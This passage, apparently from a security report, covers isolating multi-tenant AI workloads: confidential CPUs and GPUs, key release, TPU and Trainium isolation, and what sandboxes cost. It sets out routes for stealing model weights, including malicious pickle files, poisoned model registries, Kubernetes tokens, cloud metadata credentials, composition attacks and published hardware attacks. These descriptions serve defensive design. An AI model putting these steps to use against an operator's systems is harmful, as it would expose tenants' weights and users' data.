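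PCIe connections can also leak information. *NVBleed* cites earlier attacks on the links between a CPU and its devices, and Wang and Oswald include shared CPU-GPU connections among the sources of GPU leaks. Tenants behind separate PCIe switches share less of this hardware, though their traffic may still meet at the CPU.

### Storage, accounts and model registries

Most attackers would find files and accounts easier to use than any of these channels. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI agents can move laterally through files and accounts without a person at each step.

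Shared storage is the simplest route. If C's task can write to the folder that holds B's weights, the attacker can replace the file and wait for B's server to restart. If B's server loads pickle files without restrictions, the replacement runs the attacker's code inside B's micro-VM without compromising the hypervisor, the GPU or the network card.

A model registry, a store from which many servers download approved models, can spread the same attack further. An attacker who can publish to it can add a malicious version that every server installs at its next update. Servers can check a digital signature before loading a model, but this helps only if the compromised task cannot reach the signing key.

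An attacker can use a cluster-management account to start new tasks. By default, Kubernetes places a token for such an account inside each pod. A token with few permissions is fairly harmless, but one that can create pods may let the attacker start a privileged task on another machine or attach a neighbour's stored passwords to a new task. Kata Containers would put the token inside the micro-VM with the rest of the pod, where the attacker could read it.

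An attack can spread beyond one cluster through cloud credentials, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Many cloud machines have a local address from which programs can request credentials for the machine's own account. If C's task can reach that address, it may obtain permissions the operator intended only for the host. A default-deny rule should block this address for ordinary tasks.

### A broad credential and a narrow one

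C's server needs to download one model file when it starts. Suppose the example server's operator keeps all four tenants' files in one storage system and could give C's micro-VM any of three credentials:

| Credential | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | When a stolen copy stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to all storage, with no expiry | All four tenants' files | All four tenants' files | When someone cancels it |
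| Key to all storage, valid for 15 minutes | All four tenants' files | All four tenants' files | Within 15 minutes |
| Permission to read C's model file, valid for 15 minutes | C's model file | Nothing | Within 15 minutes |

Either of the first two credentials extends the blast radius to every tenant on the server and any other machine that loads files from the same storage. The attacker can copy B's weights and alter A's saved models. The third credential adds almost nothing to the blast radius, because the attacker in C's task can already read C's model in memory.

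The second row shows that a short lifetime is not enough. If B's weights take up 140 GB and the attacker can download 1 GB per second, copying them takes 140 seconds. In 15 minutes, the attacker could copy 900 GB. As long as they control the task, they may also be able to request a new credential whenever the old one expires. Expiry helps mainly after the operator has destroyed the micro-VM, because any copy of the credential the attacker took soon becomes useless.

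The operator can also keep the credential out of the guest. C's server would request its file from a small program outside the micro-VM, and that program would check the request and add the credential. The attacker could still misuse permitted requests but would have no credential to steal. The program and the service that issues short-lived credentials would need strong protection, because an attacker who took over either could act for many tenants.

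## Protecting a task when the host itself is compromised

A micro-VM protects the host from the tasks it runs, while confidential computing protects each task from the host. The CPU encrypts the task's memory and keeps the key from the host's software, so an attacker who escapes from tenant C's micro-VM gains much less.

If each of the 40 tasks in the earlier example ran in a confidential virtual machine, an attacker who escaped from one of them could still stop all 40. But as long as the hardware worked as intended, they could read only the data in the machine they had escaped from.

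### Encrypted guest memory

The two main server versions of this technology are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a circuit in the CPU's memory controller encrypts everything the guest writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the guest reads it back. If the host's kernel reads host page 91, where tenant D keeps its data, it gets only ciphertext.

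Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from overwriting D's pages or giving them to another guest. AMD therefore adds a table that records the owner of each page of physical memory. A security processor inside the CPU sets up this table. KVM can still edit C's second-level table, but if it maps host page 91 there, the CPU detects that the page belongs to D and blocks C's access.

Ordinary devices cannot read the guest's private memory either. To save a file, the guest encrypts the data and copies it to a staging buffer, an area of memory shared with the host, and the disk fetches it from there. This works for a disk or a network card, which only has to store or send the data. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs a protected area of its own.

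### How a confidential GPU receives a model

NVIDIA has offered such a protected mode since its Hopper generation. Suppose tenant B runs its server in a confidential virtual machine with one H100 passed through to it. The model reaches the GPU in six steps:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU then starts only firmware that carries a valid NVIDIA signature.
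2. The driver in B's guest and a processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for commands, error reports and data.
3. The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from a protected region of its memory.
4. B's guest requests a signed report of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA.
5. The guest sends reports from both the CPU and the GPU to a key service. If both pass its checks, the service releases the key to B's model.
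6. The guest decrypts the model in its private memory, encrypts it again with a key it shares with the GPU, and places it in a staging buffer. The GPU copies it into the protected region and decrypts it there.

Users' prompts and the model's answers travel through the same kind of encrypted channel. Both ends count the messages, so the host cannot pass off an old one as new.

Steps 4 and 5, the attestation, depend on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with fingerprints of its firmware to produce the key that signs its report. The guest checks the signature, confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates behind it, and compares up to 64 measurements with the reference values. Those values are specific to each firmware version, so genuine but outdated firmware may still pass. An owner can exclude versions with known flaws by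 also setting a minimum version in the key service's rules.

To test how well an H100 blocks access from the host, Gu and colleagues read every location in its 16 MB of control registers. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the locations returned data. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did. NVIDIA has not published what these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harmless.

The researchers also found gaps in the protection of the channel between the guest and the GPU, and reported them to NVIDIA. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves details such as queue positions readable. An attacker on the host can therefore follow the pattern of commands, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The signal that the GPU has finished wiping memory is also unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

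These leaks are much less serious than the loss of a model's weights. However, the weights and prompts pass through CUDA, which is partly closed-source, and Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects them. Their machine also supported only one GPU per confidential guest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* used eight B200s in confidential-computing mode, but it measured speed and assumed the protection worked.

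### Confidential containers

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, combines this protection with Kata's micro-VMs. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that gives each Kata virtual machine encrypted memory and a GPU in confidential mode. The container image is encrypted too, and only the guest unpacks it, so the host never holds a readable copy of the program or the model.

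When the container needs the model's key, an agent in the guest contacts the Key Broker Service. The broker passes the hardware reports to an attestation service, which compares them with a list of known-good values and can request a hardware check from NVIDIA or Intel. If everything matches, the broker gives the agent a token, which the agent uses to request the key.

The table compares what an attacker gains from three positions on the example server, assuming the attacker has no further flaw to exploit.

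| Attacker controls | Ordinary micro-VMs | Confidential containers |
|---|---|---|
| C's task | C's data | C's data |
| The host | Every tenant's data, and the power to stop every task | The power to stop every task, and a view of when and how much data moves |
| B's server program | B's model and its users' prompts | B's model and its users' prompts |

The combination protects both the operator and the tenants. But encryption also hides C's malicious program from the operator, who can't scan the guest's memory for signs of an attack and has to rely on outside evidence such as network traffic.

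### Where the model's key should be kept

A service built on this hardware is only as secure as the rules for releasing its keys. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a design for a whole service in which the model's owner encrypts the weights before uploading them to ordinary cloud storage. A small loader program in the protected environment later fetches the weights, obtains the key and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect it, and the same loader can serve many models.

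The owner can put the key service in one of three places:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the owner's account | Simple, and may already support attestation | Someone who takes over the account or the provider can change the rules |
| A machine the owner controls | The cloud provider cannot change the rules | The owner has to build a secure service and connect to it over an outside network |
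| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | Difficult to build, partly because the environment may have no permanent storage |

The first option is the most convenient, but it can undo much of the protection. An attacker who steals the password of B's cloud administrator could edit one rule to give themselves permission to decrypt, then download the weights from storage without attacking the CPU or GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the strictest security levels for model weights effectively require the third option. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when the model needs to load.

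Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If B alone builds the loader, users cannot be sure that B has not added code to copy their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the source code to everyone involved and using a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. Users or auditors can then build the loader themselves and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation report.

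Old versions of the loader are also a risk. Suppose B fixes a flaw in its loader but forgets to remove the old version from the key service's list. An attacker on the host can start the old version, wait for it to pass attestation and receive the key, and then exploit the flaw. The key service should also refuse a loader in debug mode, because the host can read its memory.

A cloud provider that decrypts users' prompts at its gateway can read them there, even if the model runs in a protected environment. To prevent this, the user's device can check the environment's attestation report and then encrypt the prompt so that only that environment can decrypt it.

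### What attestation does not detect

If attestation checked only the server software, it would miss the program hidden in C's model file. C's server would start with the expected code, then load the file and run the attacker's program inside encrypted memory. Encrypted memory would also not stop the vLLM flaw that mixed up Alice's and Bob's conversations, because the attacker was already inside the server program. NVIDIA lists such application flaws among the risks that Confidential Containers does not cover, along with insecure networks, insecure storage and attacks on availability.

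Attestation can also mislead a user about which machine is answering. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let the user check a genuine protected server while diverting the connection to a compromised one, which then received the user's data. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

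### Attacks on the protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the CPU protections. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000. The attack exploits the CPU's deterministic encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. The team extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including some that sign attestation reports.

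TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's protection without breaking into a GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, as SecurityWeek explains. With a stolen attestation key, a dishonest operator can make an unprotected machine look genuine. B's key service might then release the key that decrypts B's model, which would let the operator read the weights.

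AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks. SC Media reported that Intel did not intend to issue a fix either.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with physical access can also alter what a confidential guest does. The attack uses a small board, installed in minutes, that discards some of the CPU's writes to memory. If a guest changes a stored value from 1 to 0 and the board discards the write, the guest later reads 1. The old value still decrypts correctly, so the CPU does not detect the lost write. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to switch a guest into debug mode and forge its attestation reports.

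These two attacks require someone to open the server, so an attacker who arrived through C's model file could not carry them out. Two 2026 attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP are more relevant to an escape because they need only software on the host. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a hostile host can redirect the security processor's main-memory reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The processor's start-up checks pass, but important memory protections are never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential guest's memory or forge its attestation report.

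The other attack, Skyfall, recovers data that a confidential guest has left in the CPU's innermost data cache. To predict which part of this cache to read, the CPU calculates a short code from the address. Different addresses can have the same code, so a program on the host can choose an address that briefly leads the CPU to the guest's data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Skyfall only leaks data, whereas Mior can also change it.

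Confidential computing therefore makes an escape less useful to an attacker, but not harmless. An attacker on the host now also needs a flaw in the CPU's protections. Gu and colleagues point out that owners need to install firmware updates promptly to fix such flaws. Updates do not help against a dishonest employee with a TEE.fail device, so a model's owner also has to consider who can enter the data centre.

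### What the SL5 Standard asks of accelerators

A draft standard for the most valuable AI models is meant to reduce this dependence on the CPU. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND defined in 2024 for protecting model weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker with the resources of a powerful state, comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

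The draft's main requirements for accelerators are:

| Requirement | What the accelerator has to do |
|---|---|
| Memory isolation | Keep the host out of memory that holds sensitive data, under rules that even the host's administrator cannot override |
| Encrypted links | Encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, using its own hardware |
| Signed code only | Check the signature on every program before running it, including the small routines that make up a model's calculation |
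| Attestation | Prove its identity and firmware to a distant party without relying on the host |
| Tamper protection | Resist or detect physical attacks wherever it holds unencrypted data |

Thiergart and colleagues judge that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short of the first and third requirements because their memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's protected environment. Wang and Oswald found that most designs for protected GPU computing also rely on the CPU, in their case to protect the driver. This dependence matters because, as Mior shows, an attacker who breaks the CPU's protections can reach the guest that controls the GPU. Thiergart and colleagues add that commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they cover.

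Signing individual routines is not enough either. If an accelerator may run two signed routines, one that multiplies matrices and one that copies data to the output, a hostile host could use the second to copy out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two remedies. The accelerator could accept only an approved sequence of routines, or the owner could combine the routines into larger ones and verify that these do not leak data.

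In addition to accelerator protections, the draft places the weights in an isolated network, the Weight Enclave, and requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At an illustrative limit of 1 million bits per second, copying 1 TB of weights would take about 93 days, even if every other defence failed. AI-written experiments run outside the enclave, in physical or virtual machines with few privileges. Micro-VMs suit these experiments well, because the code may be hostile but has no direct access to the weights.

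### Ascend-CC

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, presented a design that needs no protected environment on the CPU. They built it on the Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator from Huawei. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, describe nearly the same design in more detail. They treat everything on the host as hostile, including the accelerator's driver:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a separate key with the accelerator. They encrypt the model and the prompt before either reaches the host.
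2. The host copies the encrypted data to the accelerator and tells it to run the model.
3. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory that holds the data.
4. It checks the planned sequence of operations, then decrypts the model and the prompt.
5. It runs the model and encrypts the answer with the user's key.
6. It gives the host access to the encrypted answer and erases the prompt.

The order matters because a host that still had access after step 4 could read the weights. If the host interrupts step 3, decryption does not begin.

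Step 4 defends against composition attacks. Suppose a model consists of three routines at addresses 100, 200 and 300. The model's owner provides a code that depends on the contents and order of the routines, and the user's device provides another that depends on their addresses. If the host adds a routine at address 400 that copies the weights into the answer, the accelerator stops because the addresses no longer match. It also stops if the host replaces the routine at address 200, because the contents no longer match. The accelerator also prevents the host from placing the answer in memory that already holds the weights.

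After the initial set-up, the prototype ran a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters only 0.028% slower. But the host can still see the model's structure, and the design does not address side channels or attacks that stop the service. It also allows only one tenant per accelerator, so C and D could not share one. Dhar and colleagues argue that large language models fill most of an accelerator's memory anyway, which is a fair point for B but not for the small models that C and D run.

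The prototype needed changes to the accelerator's firmware, driver and runtime software, but no new hardware. Another manufacturer might therefore be able to add similar controls to an existing chip that already has secure key storage and can control the host's access to its memory. But firmware cannot add tamper sensors or encryption circuits to a finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to approach manufacturers during the design stage.

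The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable accelerators will be available by then as an open question. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Task Force says that, without a change of course, AI will likely be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5.

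## How TPUs, Trainium and other accelerators differ from GPUs

Security researchers have tested GPUs far more than other accelerators, but large AI companies now run their models on several kinds of chip. According to the blogger elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), and two AWS chips, Trainium and Inferentia. AMD sells data-centre GPUs under the name Instinct, and Huawei makes Ascend accelerators. A micro-VM confines code on the CPU in the same way whichever of these chips is attached, but the micro-VM's limits depend on how the chip protects its own memory and connects to the rest of the system.

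### Six questions about each chip

The TPU entries describe products on sale in November 2026. The entries on encryption at AWS and AMD follow elsiejang1's comparison from early 2026.

| Chip | Can tenants run their own low-level code? | Memory protection on the chip | Can the operator divide one chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Yes, through CUDA | Separate page tables for each program | Yes, through MIG or vGPU |
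| Google TPUs | Yes, though a compiler normally writes it | Not described in Google's machine documentation | Google rents only whole chips |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | Yes, through the Neuron Kernel Interface | Unclear | AWS rents only whole chips |
| AMD Instinct | Yes, through HIP | Separate page tables for each program | Yes, into as many as eight parts on the MI300X |
| Huawei Ascend | Yes, through Ascend C | The Ascend-CC prototype can shut out the host | Yes, on some models |

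| Chip | Connection to a virtual machine | Encryption | Smallest unit for one tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Passthrough or vGPU | Confidential mode since Hopper, with encrypted NVLink since Blackwell | Part of a GPU |
| Google TPUs | Direct access from a virtual machine on the chips' host | No confidential mode for rented TPUs yet; Google has announced one but not disclosed key details | One chip (v6e) or four (v5p, Ironwood) |
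| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | PCIe device with its driver in the guest | No equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode | One chip |
| AMD Instinct | Passthrough or SR-IOV | Encrypted link to a confidential virtual machine | Depends on the provider |
| Huawei Ascend | Passthrough or a virtual device | Research prototype only (Ascend-CC) | Depends on the provider |

Even NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks outside access to the GPU's memory without encrypting it, as elsiejang1 points out.

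AMD's method, SEV-TIO, extends a confidential virtual machine to a device such as a GPU. The two prove their identities and encrypt the PCIe link between them. The GPU has no protected environment of its own, so its security depends on the CPU.

### How a virtual machine reaches its TPUs

TPUs connect to a host machine over PCIe, as most GPUs do. A tenant rents a Linux virtual machine on that host with direct access to the chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*. The tenant usually writes a program in PyTorch or JAX, two frameworks for building models, and the XLA compiler turns the program into instructions for the TPU. The TPU exchanges data with the host by direct memory access (DMA).

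Whether other tenants can use the same host depends on the TPU version. A host for v6e, the sixth generation, has eight chips, each with its own PCIe connection. Google Cloud lists a configuration with two four-chip virtual machines on one such host, but the list doesn't show whether they can belong to different tenants. If they did, the tenants would share the host's memory chips and possibly a CPU. A tenant can avoid this by renting the eight-chip machine, which occupies the whole host. On Ironwood, the seventh generation, every virtual machine occupies a whole four-chip host.

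TPUs also exchange data through direct links that bypass their hosts, as JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* explains. Each chip connects to its four or six nearest neighbours, depending on the version. Google rents linked chips to tenants in groups called slices. The hypervisor cannot inspect traffic on these links, so the boundary between tenants depends on which links are active.

Google connects racks of 64 chips through optical switches, which use mirrors to join one fibre to another (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). Google sets the mirrors when it assigns a slice to a job. If the settings are correct, slices in different racks have no optical path between them.

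Copper cables connect the chips inside a rack, so mirrors cannot separate small slices there. An Ironwood slice can have as few as four chips, so 16 slices could fit in a block of 64. Google would need another control to keep them apart, such as disabling the links at the edge of each slice.

### gVisor's TPU support

Several containers can run in one TPU virtual machine, and gVisor can separate them from that machine's kernel. gVisor's *TPU Support* describes tpuproxy, which forwards permitted commands to the TPU driver, much as nvproxy does for NVIDIA GPUs.

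tpuproxy supports TPUs from v4 to Ironwood, but only in configurations that use a single virtual machine. An eight-chip Ironwood slice needs two machines, so it does not qualify.

This protection has a serious gap because gVisor does not check the memory addresses that a program gives the TPU for DMA. From v5 onwards, programs operate TPUs through VFIO, which can use the IOMMU to restrict the chip's access to memory. However, gVisor does not set up that restriction by default. The application has to do so, which means the operator cannot rely on the restriction to protect the rest of the machine if an attacker controls the application.

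Like nvproxy, tpuproxy does not protect against driver flaws that a permitted command can reach. On Google's Kubernetes service, the exposed kernel belongs to the customer's own virtual machine. An attacker who exploited such a flaw could reach that customer's other containers on the machine, but would also have to escape the virtual machine to reach another customer.

### Google's protected TPUs

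Google protects TPUs more strictly in one of its own services. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that uses Gemini models to process personal data from users' devices. Its "hardened TPU platform" runs only approved software and prevents administrators from opening a command line on the machines. It also uses attestation, virtual machines and IOMMU protections. Google considers the result comparable to a typical protected environment on a CPU.

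The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed this whole platform, including the TPUs, except for the AMD technology that protects its CPUs. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. Users still have to trust Google for the attestation, because Google checks it against internal reference values. The company plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence later.

Customers who rent TPUs do not get the same protection. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that TPUs could not attach to Google's confidential virtual machines, according to Google's documentation.

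Google plans to change this with TPU 8tx, which *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced on 9 November. The system uses the same TPU silicon as Google's new training system, the 8t, but a different CPU and network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. An AMD processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before allowing it to use protected memory. Prompts and weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit. During the calculation, the system relies on hardware isolation.

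Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the system as "coming soon". Because the AMD processor decides which TPUs to trust, an attack such as Mior on that processor could also undermine the TPUs' protection. TechRadar reports that Google also intends to let selected customers run TPU 8tx in their own data centres. A model's owner would then have to consider physical attacks, such as TEE.fail, by someone else's staff.

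### Nitro cards and Trainium

AWS builds its servers around Nitro cards, separate circuit boards with their own processors. The cards handle networking, storage and management, which keeps AWS's control software off the CPU that runs customers' code. Like a DPU, a Nitro card also applies the operator's network rules where an attacker in the guest cannot rewrite them.

A Trainium chip appears inside the guest as a PCIe device, and the guest's kernel loads AWS's driver for it. The Nitro cards control the guest's access to the outside world, but they therefore probably do not inspect the commands it sends to the chip, or the data that Trainium chips exchange directly over NeuronLink. For an attacker inside the guest, this arrangement is close to ordinary GPU passthrough. AWS's proof of its isolation engine does not yet cover PCI device management, so it does not establish that the arrangement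 would contain such an attacker.

elsiejang1 credits AWS with strong isolation of the surrounding machine. AWS can also verify that approved software is running before a key service releases the key to a model. But its protected environments, called Nitro Enclaves, have historically covered only the CPU. A model that leaves an enclave to run on Trainium loses the enclave's protection.

### Whether simpler chips are easier to confine

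TPUs and Trainium leave more decisions to the compiler than GPUs do, including when to move data into the chip's fast memory. A GPU's caches instead load data as programs request it. A TPU's main arithmetic unit is a grid of multipliers that reads each number once and passes it along the grid. These differences leave a spying program with fewer shared caches to fill and fewer unexpected delays to measure.

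Tenants also usually supply a model, which a compiler turns into instructions for the chip, but this is a weak defence. The compiler normally runs in the tenant's virtual machine, so an attacker who controls that machine can bypass the compiler or change its output. Developers can also write TPU routines by hand with a JAX tool called Pallas. To make the compiler a security check, the operator would have to run it outside the tenant's virtual machine, and the chip would have to reject any program the compiler hadn't signed.

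Most of the protection against neighbouring tenants on TPUs and Trainium comes from renting out whole chips, which an operator can also do with GPUs. However, this wastes capacity. If tenant C moved a 7 GB model to an Ironwood machine, the model would occupy less than 1% of the 768 GiB of accelerator memory.

The first argument against these chips is that their firmware is largely proprietary and has had little outside testing. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers had paid little attention to the security of TPUs, and described two chips for language models, from Groq and SambaNova, as not yet explored from a security perspective. NCC Group's review is a useful exception, but it covered one Google service and not the machines that customers rent.

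In large TPU networks, a compromised chip might also be able to read or change messages that pass through it if the links are not encrypted. A full v6e pod has 256 chips in a 16 × 16 grid, with links that join opposite edges. A message to the farthest chip crosses 16 links, eight in each dimension, and passes through 15 other chips. A job that fills an Ironwood pod uses 9,216 chips and 2,304 virtual machines, which gives an attacker many places to enter.

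A whole TPU is probably easier to confine than a GPU that several tenants share, but there is no good evidence that it is easier to confine than a whole GPU.

### Attacks on other accelerators

Researchers at North Carolina State University used an attack called TPUXtract to work out the structure of models on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for cameras and similar devices. They recovered details such as the type and size of each layer, but not the weights. The attack requires holding a probe close to the chip to measure its electromagnetic emissions, so a remote tenant in a data centre could not use it.

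Attackers need much less access to exploit driver flaws. In 2020 Brandon Azad of Google's Project Zero used a flaw in the driver for the Samsung Galaxy S10's AI accelerator to take over the phone's kernel from unprivileged code. The phone's driver is unrelated to those for TPUs or Trainium, but tpuproxy cannot contain this kind of flaw.

Islam and colleagues also describe their own group's study of how bit flips in accelerators shared by several tenants could make a model misclassify chosen inputs while it otherwise kept working. An attacker would need a way to cause those flips from a neighbouring task. The researchers call the work preliminary because it examined the models and did not reproduce any particular chip's behaviour.

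None of these attacks let one cloud tenant read another's data on a data-centre TPU or Trainium chip. This is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers have looked for one that does.

### One policy across several chips

A policy written for NVIDIA GPUs can fail without warning on another chip. Suppose tenant B runs its model on one of Google Cloud's Confidential G4 machines, which can prove that both the CPU and the GPU are in protected mode. When GPUs run short, a scheduler moves the task to an Ironwood TPU. B still has its own virtual machine and whole chips, so the move satisfies a rule that requires only "a dedicated virtual machine and accelerator". But an attacker on the host may now be able to read B's weights.

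If B's key service requires attestation from both the CPU and the accelerator, it will not release the model's key and the task will not start. This is inconvenient but safe. A rule that requires confidential computing only "where available" would let the task start without that protection.

A model that passes through several chips can leak from any of them. Suppose B trains its model on TPUs, tests it on AMD GPUs and serves it on NVIDIA GPUs, with a full copy of the weights at each stage. As an illustration, let the chance of theft be 10% at the first stage and 1% at each of the others. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

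1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 11.8%

The whole pipeline is slightly less secure than its weakest stage. Eliminating the risk at the two stronger stages would reduce the total risk only to 10%, while halving the risk at the weakest stage would reduce it to 6.9%.

This calculation assumes that every stage holds the same secret. B could use the less protected chips for public models and keep its valuable weights on hardware that meets its rules. elsiejang1 warns that this separation becomes harder to maintain as companies use more kinds of chip. B can make it easier by writing the policy as a list of required protections and having the scheduler reject any chip whose protections it cannot verify.

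## What isolation costs in speed, capacity and upkeep

A scheduler that rejects weakly protected chips has fewer machines to choose from, so tenant B may wait longer or pay more. Stronger boundaries on the machine itself also have drawbacks, because a sandbox takes time to start, slows some of the work inside it, can leave hardware idle, and gives engineers more software to maintain. These drawbacks are usually modest for CPU tasks, but idle hardware can cost far more than lost speed when the task runs on a GPU.

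### Starting a sandbox

Published start times for a single product can differ almost twentyfold because they cover different parts of startup. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that Firecracker boots in about 125 milliseconds, but this covers only the virtual machine. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured the complete start of a container, which took much longer. That paper promotes a sandbox from the company Edera that competes with Firecracker.

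| Sandbox | What the figure covers | Start time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Virtual machine only | 0.125 s | *The Computer System Trail* |
| Ordinary container (Docker) | Complete container start | 0.57 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| gVisor | Complete container start | 0.68 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Kata Containers | Complete container start | 1.9 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
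| Firecracker | Complete container start | 2.4 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| gVisor on Google's Kubernetes service | Vendor's general figure | Under 0.2 s | Google Cloud |
| Micro-VM on Google's Kubernetes service | Vendor's general figure | 1 to 2 s | Google Cloud |

An extra second or two of start-up time makes no difference to a week-long training job, but it can account for most of the time an agent's short command takes. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python call, for which a 1.9-second start would make up 97% of the total time. Sandlock therefore confines code with ordinary Linux features and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, but the code still uses the host's kernel.

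Operators can hide the start-up delay by keeping sandboxes ready. They need as many as the rate of new requests multiplied by the start time. At 100 requests per second, a start time of 0.125 seconds requires 13 ready sandboxes, while 1.9 seconds requires 190. If each of those 190 has a fixed overhead of 130 MiB, Google's figure for its micro-VMs, they occupy about 24 GiB of memory while idle.

Restoring a snapshot also avoids most of the startup delay. *Nanvix* (2026) describes a research operating system that started about 100 times faster than Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor when they booted Linux from scratch. When they restored a snapshot instead, their start times were similar to that of Nanvix, so most of the delay comes from booting Linux rather than from the hardware boundary.

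Loading software packages and data also takes time. *Readie* (2026) presents a sandbox that keeps them loaded in its memory snapshots, which shortened both start-up and total running time in a test of 15,000 scripts. However, the sandbox uses container-level isolation, which is weaker than a virtual machine's.

Micro-VMs can still be cheap enough for short sessions. Browser Use, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, gives each session its own Firecracker micro-VM. *How We Made Cloud Browsers 3x Cheaper and Faster* (Mato, 2026) reports that sessions now start in under a second and that the price fell from $0.06 to $0.02 per hour. These figures are the company's own and reflect a rebuild of the whole service.

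### Google's 100,000 sandboxes

Training an AI agent by trial and error can require thousands of sandboxes at once. *gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) reports that Google used Ray, a system that distributes work over a cluster, to start 100,000 gVisor sandboxes across thousands of machines in 17.3 seconds.

This vendor figure amounts to about 5,800 sandboxes per second. On 2,000 machines, for example, each machine would have started 50 sandboxes, at about three per second. The test is therefore better evidence of how well Ray coordinates a large cluster than of how fast gVisor starts on one machine. Ray's developers claim start times under 100 milliseconds, partly because the sandboxes run inside existing pods. They also warn that the software is at an early stage and may change or be withdrawn.

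A fast start does not help much if the machine is already full. Moritz, Kim and Zhang (2026) write in *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* that memory usually limits how much work each machine can do. On a development machine with 14 CPUs, one test of a coding agent took 29 seconds when run alone, and the median rose to 45 seconds when they ran four tests at a time.

Comparing such figures between companies is difficult. ComputeSDK, which benchmarks sandbox providers, had to postpone its 100,000-sandbox test in June 2026. Snelling (2026), in *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far*, explains that an early version of the test sent up to 10,000 requests from one machine and so measured that machine's limits.

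In *Fixing the AI Infra Scale Problem*, Huici says that Unikraft, the vendor he runs, can fit a million sandboxes on one server. If the server had 2 TB of memory, each sandbox would have about 2 MB, so nearly all of them would have to be asleep. This could suit agents that wait for hours between requests, but not agents that are all compiling code at once.

### Memory and processor time

Published memory figures for micro-VMs also count different things. *The Computer System Trail* reports 3 MB for each Firecracker process, which excludes the guest's kernel and programs. Google Cloud's micro-VMs have a fixed overhead of 130 MiB and a quarter of a virtual CPU per pod. Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* gives a default size of 2 GB and one core for the whole virtual machine, including the customer's program. For the host with 40 tasks from the earlier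 example, these figures give:

| What the figure counts | Memory for 40 micro-VMs | Processor time for 40 micro-VMs |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker's own process | 120 MB | Not included |
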